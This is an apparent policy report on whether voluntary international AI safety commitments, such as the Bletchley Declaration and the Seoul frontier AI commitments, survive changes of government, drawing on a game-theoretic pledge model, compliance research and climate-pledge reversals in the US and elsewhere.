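# How durable are voluntary international AI safety commitments when political leadership changes?

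## What has been promised on AI safety, and what counts as a promise lasting?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by governments and companies about how they will develop, test and oversee advanced AI systems. No court or treaty body can enforce them. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the founding texts date from between July 2023 and May 2024, when Joe Biden was president of the United States and Rishi Sunak was prime minister of the United Kingdom. British voters replaced Sunak's government in July 2024, six weeks after the last of these texts, and Donald Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025. The early texts are the ones the new leaders inherited, though governments and companies have signed further declarations and accords since.

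It is hard to judge from AI alone whether such promises outlast the people who made them, because the record is only about three years long and includes only a few cases of turnover (a change in the person or party leading a government). Climate policy has a longer record. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly every country has published climate pledges that nobody can force it to meet. Those pledges have since been through many elections, several rounds of review and some hostile turnover, where the successor had opposed the promise.

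### The four founding texts

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted a list of promises that the Biden administration had negotiated with them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight. The companies would:

- have insiders and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), including help with weapons, hacking and self-replication;
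- work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- prioritise research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

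The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that released a model slightly weaker than the industry's best had no obligations under them. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the White House then changed the test to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

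The companies said they intended their promises to hold until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration described the promises as a first step toward binding rules. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The administration pledged to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but Wang and colleagues found that it had created no mechanism to monitor what they did.

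On 30 October 2023, the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) and the European Union published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Crouse, 2023, *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*). The code lists eleven actions for AI developers. Many repeat the White House list almost word for word, while others cover technical standards, personal data and intellectual property. Organisations may endorse the code, but it came with no list of signatories. Its firmest promises are those of the governments, which committed to keep the code under review and to develop proposals for tools that would monitor whether organisations follow it.

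The G7 did act on the monitoring promise, but slowly. Japan chaired the group in 2023, and under Italy's presidency in 2024 it asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, to work out a mechanism. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened in February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round. A second version followed in May 2026 under the French presidency. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report and invited them to update every year, though reporting remains voluntary. The launch list included OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and a preparatory school, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta.

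On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that mainly concerned what the states themselves would do. It was the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). The signatories acknowledged that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm (UK government, 2023, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*). They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own risk-based policies, and support an international research network. They set no number or standard for judging whether a signatory had failed to comply, and the only date was a plan to meet again in 2024.

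The Bletchley summit led to further meetings and work on AI safety. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported that South Korea would host a second summit within six months and France a third about a year after the first. The British government also told the UK Parliament about two other results of the summit effort, a report on the state of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

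The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 produced several texts with different signatories and levels of commitment. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, with an annexed statement of intent on building a network of safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement the next day. China had signed at Bletchley but is on neither list in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers went further than Bletchley by planning to work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which a model's risks would be severe. They aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit, but included no procedure for checking whether anyone did this work.

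### The Seoul company commitments, clause by clause

Sixteen companies made their own promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced them, but the leaders' declaration only "notes" them, so the states took on no duty to police them. Nine of the sixteen companies were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit (MLex, 2025).

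The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. It opens by saying that each company would publish a safety framework by the summit in France. The framework would state which severe risks the company will test for and what it will do if they are too high. Eight numbered clauses describe how the companies would manage those risks.

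Under clause I, the company promises to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. Under clause II, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced. It must explain how it chose them, give examples, and track how close its models come to them. A note adds that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Clause III covers measures to keep risk below the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights.

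Clause IV contains the strictest promise in any of the founding texts. A company whose model reaches a risk threshold may continue only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. If no safeguards can do so, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The remaining clauses support these four. Companies would keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk (V) and assign staff and resources to this work (VI). They would publish how they are implementing the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit (VII). They would explain what part outsiders play, "if at all", in checking them (VIII).

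METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes examples of thresholds from OpenAI's framework in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could, for instance, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and safeguards must then be in place during development too.

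Clause IV is less strict than it sounds, because the company chooses the threshold, tests the model and judges the remaining risk. The preamble also allows a company's approach to "evolve" as the science changes, provided the company explains the change publicly. A company could therefore raise a threshold, publish its reasons and still comply with the letter of the commitments. Not every company wrote the clause into its own policy. Of the twelve frameworks that METR reviewed in December 2025, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

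Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at the Seoul summit, although the organisers had approached others (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments with similar language on red-teaming and transparency. Singer thinks the Seoul text probably inspired it, but notes that the Seoul commitments focus on red lines and what to do when a model crosses one, while the Chinese set goes further on data security, infrastructure and open-source models.

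### What a change of government does to each kind of promise

Ministers sign a declaration on behalf of their country, so the signature stays in place after an election and the new leader has to decide whether to honour, ignore or renounce it. The UK remained a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration when Sunak left office, although the British government's website now labels the declaration as a publication of the "2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government". New Zealand joined in October 2024, after the government that convened the summit had been replaced.

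A national election doesn't change who runs a company, so political turnover affects a company's promise indirectly, through the government that received it. That government may stop asking for reports, drop its threat of regulation, or make clear that it prefers faster AI development.

The Seoul commitments are quite exposed to changes in political leadership, because they say that companies' "home governments" may test models, help define thresholds, and receive details too sensitive to publish. Judging by headquarters, the United States is the home government of eleven of the twenty signatories, so a single American election changed the administration that fills this role for more than half of them.

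The White House commitments depend even more on who is in office, because the administration that negotiated them was also the only body that had undertaken to hold the companies to them. Formally, they remain in effect until equivalent regulation comes into force, so they do not end when a president leaves office, and they never expire if a new government abandons regulation. But a company that signed partly because it expected binding rules would then have less reason to keep its commitments.

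### Four measures of durability

Whether a promise "survived" a change of government often depends on what one looks at. Daniel Bodansky, a scholar of climate law, faced a similar problem when he wrote for the Carnegie Council in December 2015 about whether a Paris deal needed to be legally binding. Following the economist Scott Barrett, he divided the effectiveness of an international regime into the ambition of its provisions, the level of participation and the degree of compliance. He observed that legal force could affect who joins and what they are willing to promise, as well as compliance, which is what advocates of binding law mostly think about.

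Durability needs the same three, plus one for the machinery that carries a promise from one government to the next:

- *Membership*: whether the promise-maker still formally belongs to the agreement or stands by its signature.
- *Ambition*: how much the promise demands compared with what the promise-maker would do anyway.
- *Delivery*: whether the promise-maker carries out the promised actions.
- *Institutions*: the offices, budgets and networks that exist to carry out the promise.

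Membership is the easiest to observe and probably the least informative. Ambition is the hardest to observe because it requires estimating what would have happened without the promise. For example, a company that promises to guard its model weights may have done so anyway for commercial reasons. Delivery is between the two in difficulty, and vague wording makes it harder to judge. The White House commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators to assess the signatories.

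A promise can do well on one measure and badly on another. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. 01.AI and MiniMax had joined only days before the deadline, so they had little time to meet it. All six remained signatories, so their promise had lasted as measured by membership, even though they had failed the first and simplest test of delivery. This happened without an election, but a new government can do the same to a state's promise by weakening it or its delivery without formally leaving the agreement. Such backsliding does not show up in a count of members.

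### Pledge and review: how the Paris Agreement works

In a system of pledge and review, each party sets its own promise and all parties meet periodically to examine progress. The Paris Agreement is the largest working example. *Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2021) describes two designs that climate diplomacy tried earlier. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed countries internationally negotiated, legally binding limits on emissions, but few were willing to accept another round. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 let countries choose their own pledges, but it was a political agreement without legal force, and some of the pledges were too vague to understand. Paris combined self-chosen pledges with a treaty that regulates how countries make and report on them.

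The cycle begins when a country submits a climate pledge of its own choosing, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The pledge goes into a public registry, and a new one is due every five years.

Between pledges, each country submits a report every two years with an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track progress toward its NDC. Technical experts review the report, and other governments then discuss it with the country concerned. Developing countries that lack the capacity to do all this have some flexibility.

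The parties also conduct a global stocktake every five years, beginning in 2023. It measures their collective progress, not that of individual countries, toward the treaty's goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The results are supposed to inform the next NDCs, each of which should go further than the last. The treaty's design depends on these increases because the first pledges were too weak to meet the goal, as the parties acknowledged at the time.

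The legal force of each step depends on small differences of wording in the treaty, which appears in full in the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* (the UNFCCC is the 1992 UN climate convention to which Paris belongs):

| What a country is to do | Treaty wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a new NDC every five years | "shall" | Binding |
| Take domestic measures aimed at meeting the NDC | "shall" | Binding, as a duty to try |
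| Report emissions and progress | "shall" | Binding |
| Make each NDC stronger than the last | "will" | Expectation |
| Adopt economy-wide emission cuts, if a developed country | "should" | Recommendation |
| Achieve the NDC | "intends to achieve" | No obligation |

Suppose a country pledges to cut its emissions by 40 percent by 2030 but cuts them by only 25 percent. It has not breached the treaty by missing the target, provided that it took measures aimed at reaching it. Its own reports will reveal the shortfall, reviewers will examine it, and other governments can ask about it, but the country faces no fine or other sanction. If the same country fails to submit an NDC at all, it has breached the treaty, and a twelve-member committee can take up the case on its own initiative. Even then, under its terms, the committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

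The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, has since read these duties fairly strictly. According to the American Society of International Law, the court held in a 2025 advisory opinion that countries must act with due diligence and that their successive NDCs must together be capable of achieving the temperature goal. This limits a government's freedom to submit an empty pledge. But missing a target is still not a breach by itself, and there is no means of enforcing an advisory opinion.

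The Paris Agreement also has rules for leaving. A country can give notice of withdrawal only once the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect at least a year after that. For the countries that were in when the agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, this ruled out any exit before 4 November 2020. That delay happened to match the length of an American presidential term, but after the first three years a new government has to wait only one year. The founding AI texts contain no exit procedure, so a government that loses interest in the Bletchley Declaration can stop taking part immediately, without giving notice or announcing that it has left.

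## Why would a new government keep a promise it did not make?

A government that inherits a voluntary promise has no legal duty to carry it out, and it may have campaigned against the people who made it. If it keeps the promise anyway, either it wanted to do most of the work regardless or it expects stopping to have bad consequences for it. Political scientists have studied both possibilities, mostly in climate, trade and monetary agreements. The model in *Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith, 2025) suits inherited promises particularly well, because it includes an election between the pledge and the work of meeting it.

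### A pledge, an election and a review

The model describes a single country in which a Green party and a Brown party compete for office. Both gain from lower global emissions, but cutting emissions at home costs the Brown party more. The median voter's costs lie between the two. Events then happen in order:

1. The party in office sets a pledge, which is an amount of emission cuts.
2. The median voter sees the pledge, predicts what each party would do about it, and picks one, taking into account everything else that matters in an election.
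3. The winner decides how much effort to put into cutting emissions.
4. Other countries review the result. If the effort seems to fall short of the pledge, they criticise the governing party publicly ("naming and shaming"), and it pays a cost in reputation.

In the model, foreign governments penalize whichever party holds office at the review if the pledge has been broken, even if that party's opponents made it. Voters look only at what each party would do next, so they don't punish anyone for breaking a promise.

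Either party gains 1 from each unit of effort and loses (L/2)*a*² from an effort of size *a*, where L is higher for the Brown party. With no pledge in place, a party would choose its preferred effort, 1/L, where the added loss from one more unit equals the added gain.

### The largest pledge a successor will keep

Suppose that reviewers can tell exactly how much effort a government made. A party keeps any pledge at or below its preferred effort without trying. If the pledge is higher, the party has two sensible options. It can meet a pledge of size *y*, which leaves it with *y* − (L/2)*y*², or it can go back to its preferred effort and accept a shaming cost of S, which leaves it with 1/(2L) − S. It gains nothing by stopping in between, since it would pay for the extra effort and still suffer the shaming. Comparing the two payoffs gives the largest pledge the party will keep:

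(1 + √(2LS)) / L

A Brown party with L = 2 prefers an effort of 0.5. It will keep pledges of up to 1.0 if S is 0.25, but only up to 0.7 if S is 0.04.

| Inherited pledge | Effort if S = 0.25 | Effort if S = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the lower shaming cost, keeping a pledge of 1.0 would give the party a net benefit of 0 (1.0 in benefits minus 1.0 in costs), while breaking it would give 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. The party therefore breaks the pledge. It then incurs the full shaming cost however close it comes to 1.0, so it has no reason to reach even 0.7. A pledge set too high therefore constrains a hostile successor less than a moderate pledge would.

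This matters to a Green government that expects to lose. Suppose its L is 1, so it prefers an effort of 1.0. Melnick and Smith show that if it cares only about emissions, and voters pay little attention to climate policy, it should pledge 1.0 only when the Brown party's shaming cost is at least 0.25. With a shaming cost of 0.04, it should pledge 0.7, the most its opponents would honour. If it wins after all, it will still make an effort of 1.0 despite the lower pledge. The Brown party can't constrain its opponents in the same way, because a low pledge doesn't stop a Green government from doing more.

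Stronger shaming increases the extra effort a successor will tolerate beyond what it prefers, but with diminishing returns. That extra effort grows with the square root of S, the penalty from shaming, so doubling it requires four times the penalty. S is also low for a party that cares little about its reputation abroad.

The drop in effort from 0.7 to 0.5 depends on the model's assumption that a government faces the same penalty whether it misses its pledge narrowly or badly. If the penalty instead grew in proportion to the shortfall, for example at a rate of 0.4 per unit, the same Brown party would make an effort of 0.7 for any pledge of 0.7 or more. Raising the pledge above 0.7 would then neither increase nor reduce effort. Which version is closer to reality probably depends on whether critics report how far a government fell short or only that it failed. Melnick and Smith also examine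 reviewers who see effort only roughly. The cut-off can then become gradual, but effort still rises with the pledge up to a point and falls once the pledge is too ambitious.

### When the reluctant party promises more

The model gives a stranger result for parties that care mainly about winning elections. The Brown party starts with a small advantage because its policy costs the median voter less. A Green government would like to remove that advantage by setting a pledge that both parties would keep, so that voters face the same cost whoever wins. A Brown government wants the costs to differ, and if the shaming cost is high enough, its best strategy is to make a pledge so ambitious that only the Green party would honour it.

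Suppose both parties face a shaming penalty of 0.25 for breaking a pledge, with L = 1 for the Green party, 2 for the Brown party and 1.5 for the median voter. The Green party would keep pledges of up to about 1.7, and the Brown party would keep pledges of up to 1.0. A Brown government that wants to stay in power therefore pledges 1.7. This makes the Green party less attractive to the median voter, who wants an effort of about 0.67 and must choose between a Green party that will deliver 1.7 and a Brown party that will deliver 0.5 and accept the criticism.

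If this is right, the ambition of a pledge is weak evidence of whether the government that made it meant to keep it, and turnover can improve delivery. In the example, a Green successor would raise its effort from 1.0 to 1.7 because of a promise that its opponents never intended to keep. As a partial illustration, Melnick and Smith point to Britain, where Boris Johnson pledged deep emission cuts in 2020 and Rishi Sunak, from the same party, postponed some of the measures behind them before an election. This doesn't show that Johnson made the pledge as a trap, and Sunak lost the election. The strategy also needs voters who can work out what a pledge will cost them under each party. An AI safety declaration that sets no numbers gives them little basis for doing so, so the result in which a government uses a pledge to constrain its successor is probably more relevant to AI.

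### What happens to compliance when the governing party changes

Under the model, compliance should weaken when a more reluctant party takes over, but some of it should survive. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) tested a similar idea on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's governing treaty. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict current account payments, which include payments for trade. The study matched signatories with similar non-signatories. The article constrained governments less after power moved from right to left, but it still had a significant effect on their behaviour, so the commitment partly outlasted the political preferences behind it.

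This result is encouraging, but it concerns a binding treaty on a subject that investors watch closely. Beth Simmons, whose earlier work on Article VIII started this line of research, argued that governments that break it damage their reputation with markets. In the model's terms, S is fairly high here. A government that stops attending AI summits faces no comparable reaction, so the IMF result is better read as a favourable case than a typical one.

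Researchers also dispute how much of the compliance the treaty caused. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) pointed out that the conditions that lead a state to sign a treaty may also explain why it later complies. The treaty would then "screen" for willing states and add little to their compliance. Defenders of Simmons's result replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and that most of the gap between the two estimates came from the choice of statistical model. When they compared only similar countries, they still found a substantial treaty effect. Changes of party help separate the two explanations because a state that was willing when it signed may be much less willing after an election. If the commitment still has an effect then, the state's original willingness is a less likely explanation.

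### Do voters punish a broken promise?

Many theories of international promises, including audience-cost theory, hold that leaders keep their commitments because voters punish those who break them. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin, 2012) examines whether people object to the broken promise itself or only to policies they already dislike.

In one experiment, about 3,500 Americans read about a president who restricts imports of European metal brackets to protect jobs at an American company. Some also read that the restrictions would violate trade agreements with Europe and lead to a lawsuit at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Others read a different objection or none. The scenario didn't say who had signed the agreements, so it is closer to an inherited promise than earlier experiments in which the same president made a military threat and then backed down.

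Among people who read no objection, 68.8 percent approved of the president's decision. Among those who read about the agreements, 58.0 percent did. Chaudoin then divided people by their views on trade:

| View on free trade | Approval, no objection given | Approval, agreement violated | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |
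| Against | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |

He concluded that a broken promise matters mostly to people who have no opinion on the policy. The table alone only weakly supports this. The 14-point drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and judging by the p-values, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence. Among people who first answered questions linking trade to job losses, news of the violation lowered approval by only 2.4 points, compared with about 10 points for everyone else. Views on trade also explained about eleven times as much of the variation in approval as the arguments people had read.

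Some of the reaction had little to do with promises. Among people with no opinion, a vague objection that the restrictions would have "adverse consequences" lowered approval by 7.6 points, though that drop could have been chance. News of the violation lowered approval about twice as much. In another follow-up, with about 500 people, Chaudoin tested reasons for objecting to a violation separately. The prospect of European retaliation, a ruling that the restrictions were illegal, and going back on one's word each lowered approval by 10 to 12 points. The first two effects were statistically significant, and the third just missed significance. A voluntary AI commitment involves no court and usually no threat of retaliation, so the broken word is usually the only one of these reasons that applies.

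Real opinion can divide along the same lines. Kenya ratified the treaty behind the International Criminal Court in 2005, and the court later pursued six Kenyan politicians over violence around the 2007 election. In a January 2012 poll that Chaudoin cites, 82 percent of people in the western region of Nyanza were happy that the court was pursuing them, but only 44 percent were in the Central region, where accused politicians had strong support.

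This makes a promise less likely to survive when the new leader campaigned against it, because that leader's supporters will tend to dislike the policy too and are unlikely to object when it is dropped. AI safety could be somewhat different if more voters have no firm view on it, but they would first have to hear that the promise was broken.

### Leaders who expect their country to default

Leaders might decide not to make a promise if they can see that a successor may abandon it. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) gave a version of this choice to 95 American policy elites with an average of 22 years' experience, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and business executives. Each read about a trade agreement and rated how likely they were to sign it on a five-point scale. The researchers then told them there was a 50 percent chance that the United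 States would fail to comply, and asked again.

Willingness to sign fell by 0.74 points on the scale, or roughly 15 percentage points. Half the participants had read that an independent body would promptly punish violations, and the other half that the treaty had no formal means of punishment. The drop was about 3 percentage points larger with formal punishment, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hafner-Burton and colleagues think that concern for reputation and informal retaliation best explain the result. Consistent with this explanation, the participants who gave the most weight to future consequences reacted most strongly to the risk of default.

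These findings support the assumption that a promise can have a downside even when nobody can enforce it. But the researchers reminded all participants that non-compliance could damage the country's credibility, and no participant stood to gain politically from signing. Leaders in office do have political reasons to sign. Hafner-Burton and colleagues mention the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States signed without a politically workable plan for making the cuts it required.

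If leaders avoid commitments that their country might break, or weaken them until a successor could accept them, the promises on record will tend to be easy to keep. A high survival rate will then be weaker evidence of durability than it seems.

### Promises that survive because they are cheap

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* to a group of optimistic scholars they called the managerial school. The managerialists had found that states generally comply with treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They argued that when states fall short, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of capacity or changes in circumstances, so the best remedies are transparency, practical help and better ways of settling disputes.

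Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but doubted that it meant much. They compared the managerialists to a school board member who counts wrong notes and finds that an orchestra plays as accurately as ever after losing three-quarters of its rehearsals. She may not have noticed that it now plays easier music. States also choose their commitments, so they may comply because they agreed to little. Judging a treaty therefore requires knowing its depth, which corresponds to ambition among the four measures of durability.

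A simple model of tariffs shows why deeper commitments are harder to sustain. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both would gain from lowering them, but each would gain even more by cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side threatens two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain cuts of more than about 37 percent.

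Several well-known treaties fit the argument. The interim agreement from the first round of US-Soviet arms talks froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the later SALT II treaty allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was very ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation through the WTO nearly automatic.

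*Play the scramble avoid the backlash* (2025), a more recent study of investment treaties, supports the same conclusion. It uses data on how countries formed, designed and left these treaties between 1980 and 2020 to argue that left-wing governments avoid the most stringent obligations, and that developing countries stay satisfied with the resulting treaties for longer.

One good reply is that the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement, as Downs and colleagues acknowledge. They doubt that the cuts were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. That is fair, but it also shows that political turnover can make a promise easier to keep. Another good reply is that some governments accept real losses to honour a commitment. When the United States pressed other countries to agree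 not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, some refused despite threats to their military aid, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed that they had already given their word.

The depth of an inherited promise, though, depends on who is in office. The pledge of 0.7 requires nothing extra from a Green government that prefers an effort of 1.0, but it requires a Brown government that prefers 0.5 to do more than it wants. A promise can therefore be shallow when it is made and become deep after an election. Compliance by the original government may be very weak evidence that the promise had an effect, while compliance by a hostile successor is much better evidence. Even then, one has to check whether the successor would have done the same anyway, perhaps because the technology had become cheaper.

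### What the model leaves out

Unlike real governments, a successor in the model can't withdraw a pledge or replace it with a weaker one. It can only keep the pledge or break it. A real government will leave an agreement if leaving does it less harm than staying and falling short, so the harm from leaving limits what shaming can achieve. This limit is probably low for the Bletchley Declaration, which a government can abandon without saying so.

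The model also treats each party's costs as fixed. In practice, a government can change its successor's costs by passing laws, training staff and paying for equipment. If this reduced L from 2 to 1.5 in the earlier example, with S still at 0.04, the successor's preferred effort would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, and the largest pledge it would keep would rise from 0.7 to about 0.9. An AI safety institute that already has staff and working relationships with companies could lower a successor's costs in this way, because running an existing institute costs less than building one.

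The model doesn't include companies. For them, a change of government matters mainly through S, because the new administration may care less whether they keep the old commitments. Under the same formula, a company with L = 2 and a promise of 1.0 would cut its effort from 1.0 to 0.5 if S fell from 0.25 to 0.04, even though nobody inside the company had changed their mind about safety. Companies can also revise many of their own promises, which is easier than breaking them.

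Finally, the model has no rivalry between states. Each country benefits from everyone's emission cuts, but other countries' cuts never change how much effort is worthwhile at home. Melnick and Smith consider this a reasonable description of Paris, which has no built-in reciprocity, but it is a doubtful description of AI. A government that believes it is in a race may think it loses more by holding back when a competitor does not. One country's broken promise would then raise L for the others and lower the largest pledge they will keep, so a single hostile turnover could weaken commitments in countries that had no election. Rivalry could also help keep a promise in place, as in the tariff model, if each side expected the other to retaliate. But each government would need to see what the other is doing and have something to withhold in response, and the founding AI texts provide for neither.

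## What happened to climate pledges when governments changed?

Between 2001 and 2025, seven governments took office in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Argentina after opposing either an inherited climate pledge or the main policy for carrying it out. The table shows how each government's actions scored on the four measures of durability.

A government ended membership if it left the agreement or renounced its country's signature. It lowered ambition if it had no target, or had one that allowed more emissions than the target it inherited. It stopped delivery if it gave up trying to meet the inherited target, and weakened delivery if it only removed some of the policies for meeting it. It cut institutions if it closed an office or ended a budget that supported the pledge.

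| Hostile turnover | Membership | Ambition | Delivery | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2001, Clinton to Bush (Kyoto) | Ended | Lowered | Stopped | Kept |
| Canada 2006, Martin to Harper (Kyoto) | Ended | Lowered | Stopped | Cut |
| Australia 2013, Rudd to Abbott (2020 target) | Kept | Kept | Weakened | Cut |
| US 2017, Obama to Trump (Paris) | Ended | Lowered | Stopped | Cut |
| Brazil 2019, Temer to Bolsonaro (Paris) | Kept | Lowered | Weakened | Cut |
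| Argentina 2023, Fernández to Milei (Paris) | Kept | Lowered | Weakened | Cut |
| US 2025, Biden to Trump (Paris and the UN climate convention) | Ended | Lowered | Stopped | Cut |

Kyoto's targets were binding, unlike Paris pledges, but any party could leave with a year's notice, which makes the Kyoto cases a reasonable comparison.

### The United States

Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, with a US target for 2008 to 2012 of 7 percent below 1990 emissions. Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify it. Senators had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any deal that set no limits for developing countries. George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001 and later announced a goal of cutting emissions per dollar of economic output by 18 percent over ten years, which allowed total emissions to rise as the economy grew. The reversal gave up few actual emissions cuts, because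 Clinton had no programme capable of meeting the original target. Bush also kept the US in the underlying UN climate convention, the UNFCCC, so American negotiators kept attending the talks and the government kept reporting its emissions.

Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, pledging to cut emissions to 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave the agreement and immediately stop carrying out the pledge. His administration also ended payments to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt. The agreement's three-year rule on withdrawals delayed the formal exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country became a member again on 19 February 2021,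 after 107 days outside. He then committed to a cut of 50 to 52 percent by 2030, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, and in December 2024 he committed to a cut of 61 to 66 percent by 2035.

At Copenhagen, Obama pledged that the United States would cut its emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020. The country met that pledge, with 2020 emissions about a fifth below the 2005 level, even though Trump, who was then president, opposed the policy. Emissions fell mostly because gas and renewables had displaced coal and the pandemic had reduced travel. Emissions alone are therefore a poor guide to whether a successor kept a promise.

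Trump began withdrawing from Paris again in January 2025, and this exit took effect on 27 January 2026. By then his administration had already stopped most of the work. As Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American exits describes, in 2025 it:

- failed to report the country's emissions, in breach of the UNFCCC;
- stopped paying into the convention's core budget, of which the United States normally provides about 22 percent;
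- sent no delegation to the year's UN climate summit;
- missed two plenary meetings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, having never missed one since its founding in 1988.

The United States had also cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, and NASA had ended its contract for a technical unit that supported the IPCC. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed the finding that had been the basis for federal regulation of greenhouse gases.

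The US government then moved to leave the UNFCCC, which no country had ever done. According to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026), it gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the exit takes effect a year later. In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party to the treaty, although it has stopped funding it, submitting reports and attending meetings. Paul Watkinson, a veteran French negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the formal exit would not change what the country was likely to do.

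Withdrawing from the UN climate convention could change how easily a later American president can return to the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention may join it. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether that approval still counts. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator who helped design the Paris Agreement, and Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School think a president could rejoin the convention without another vote. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School notes that no court has tested this theory. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, believes a new vote would be necessary and that there is effectively "no way back". If Biniaz is right, rejoining would take 90 days for the convention and another 30 for Paris. Even then, unless Trump changes course, the country will have been outside Paris for about three years.

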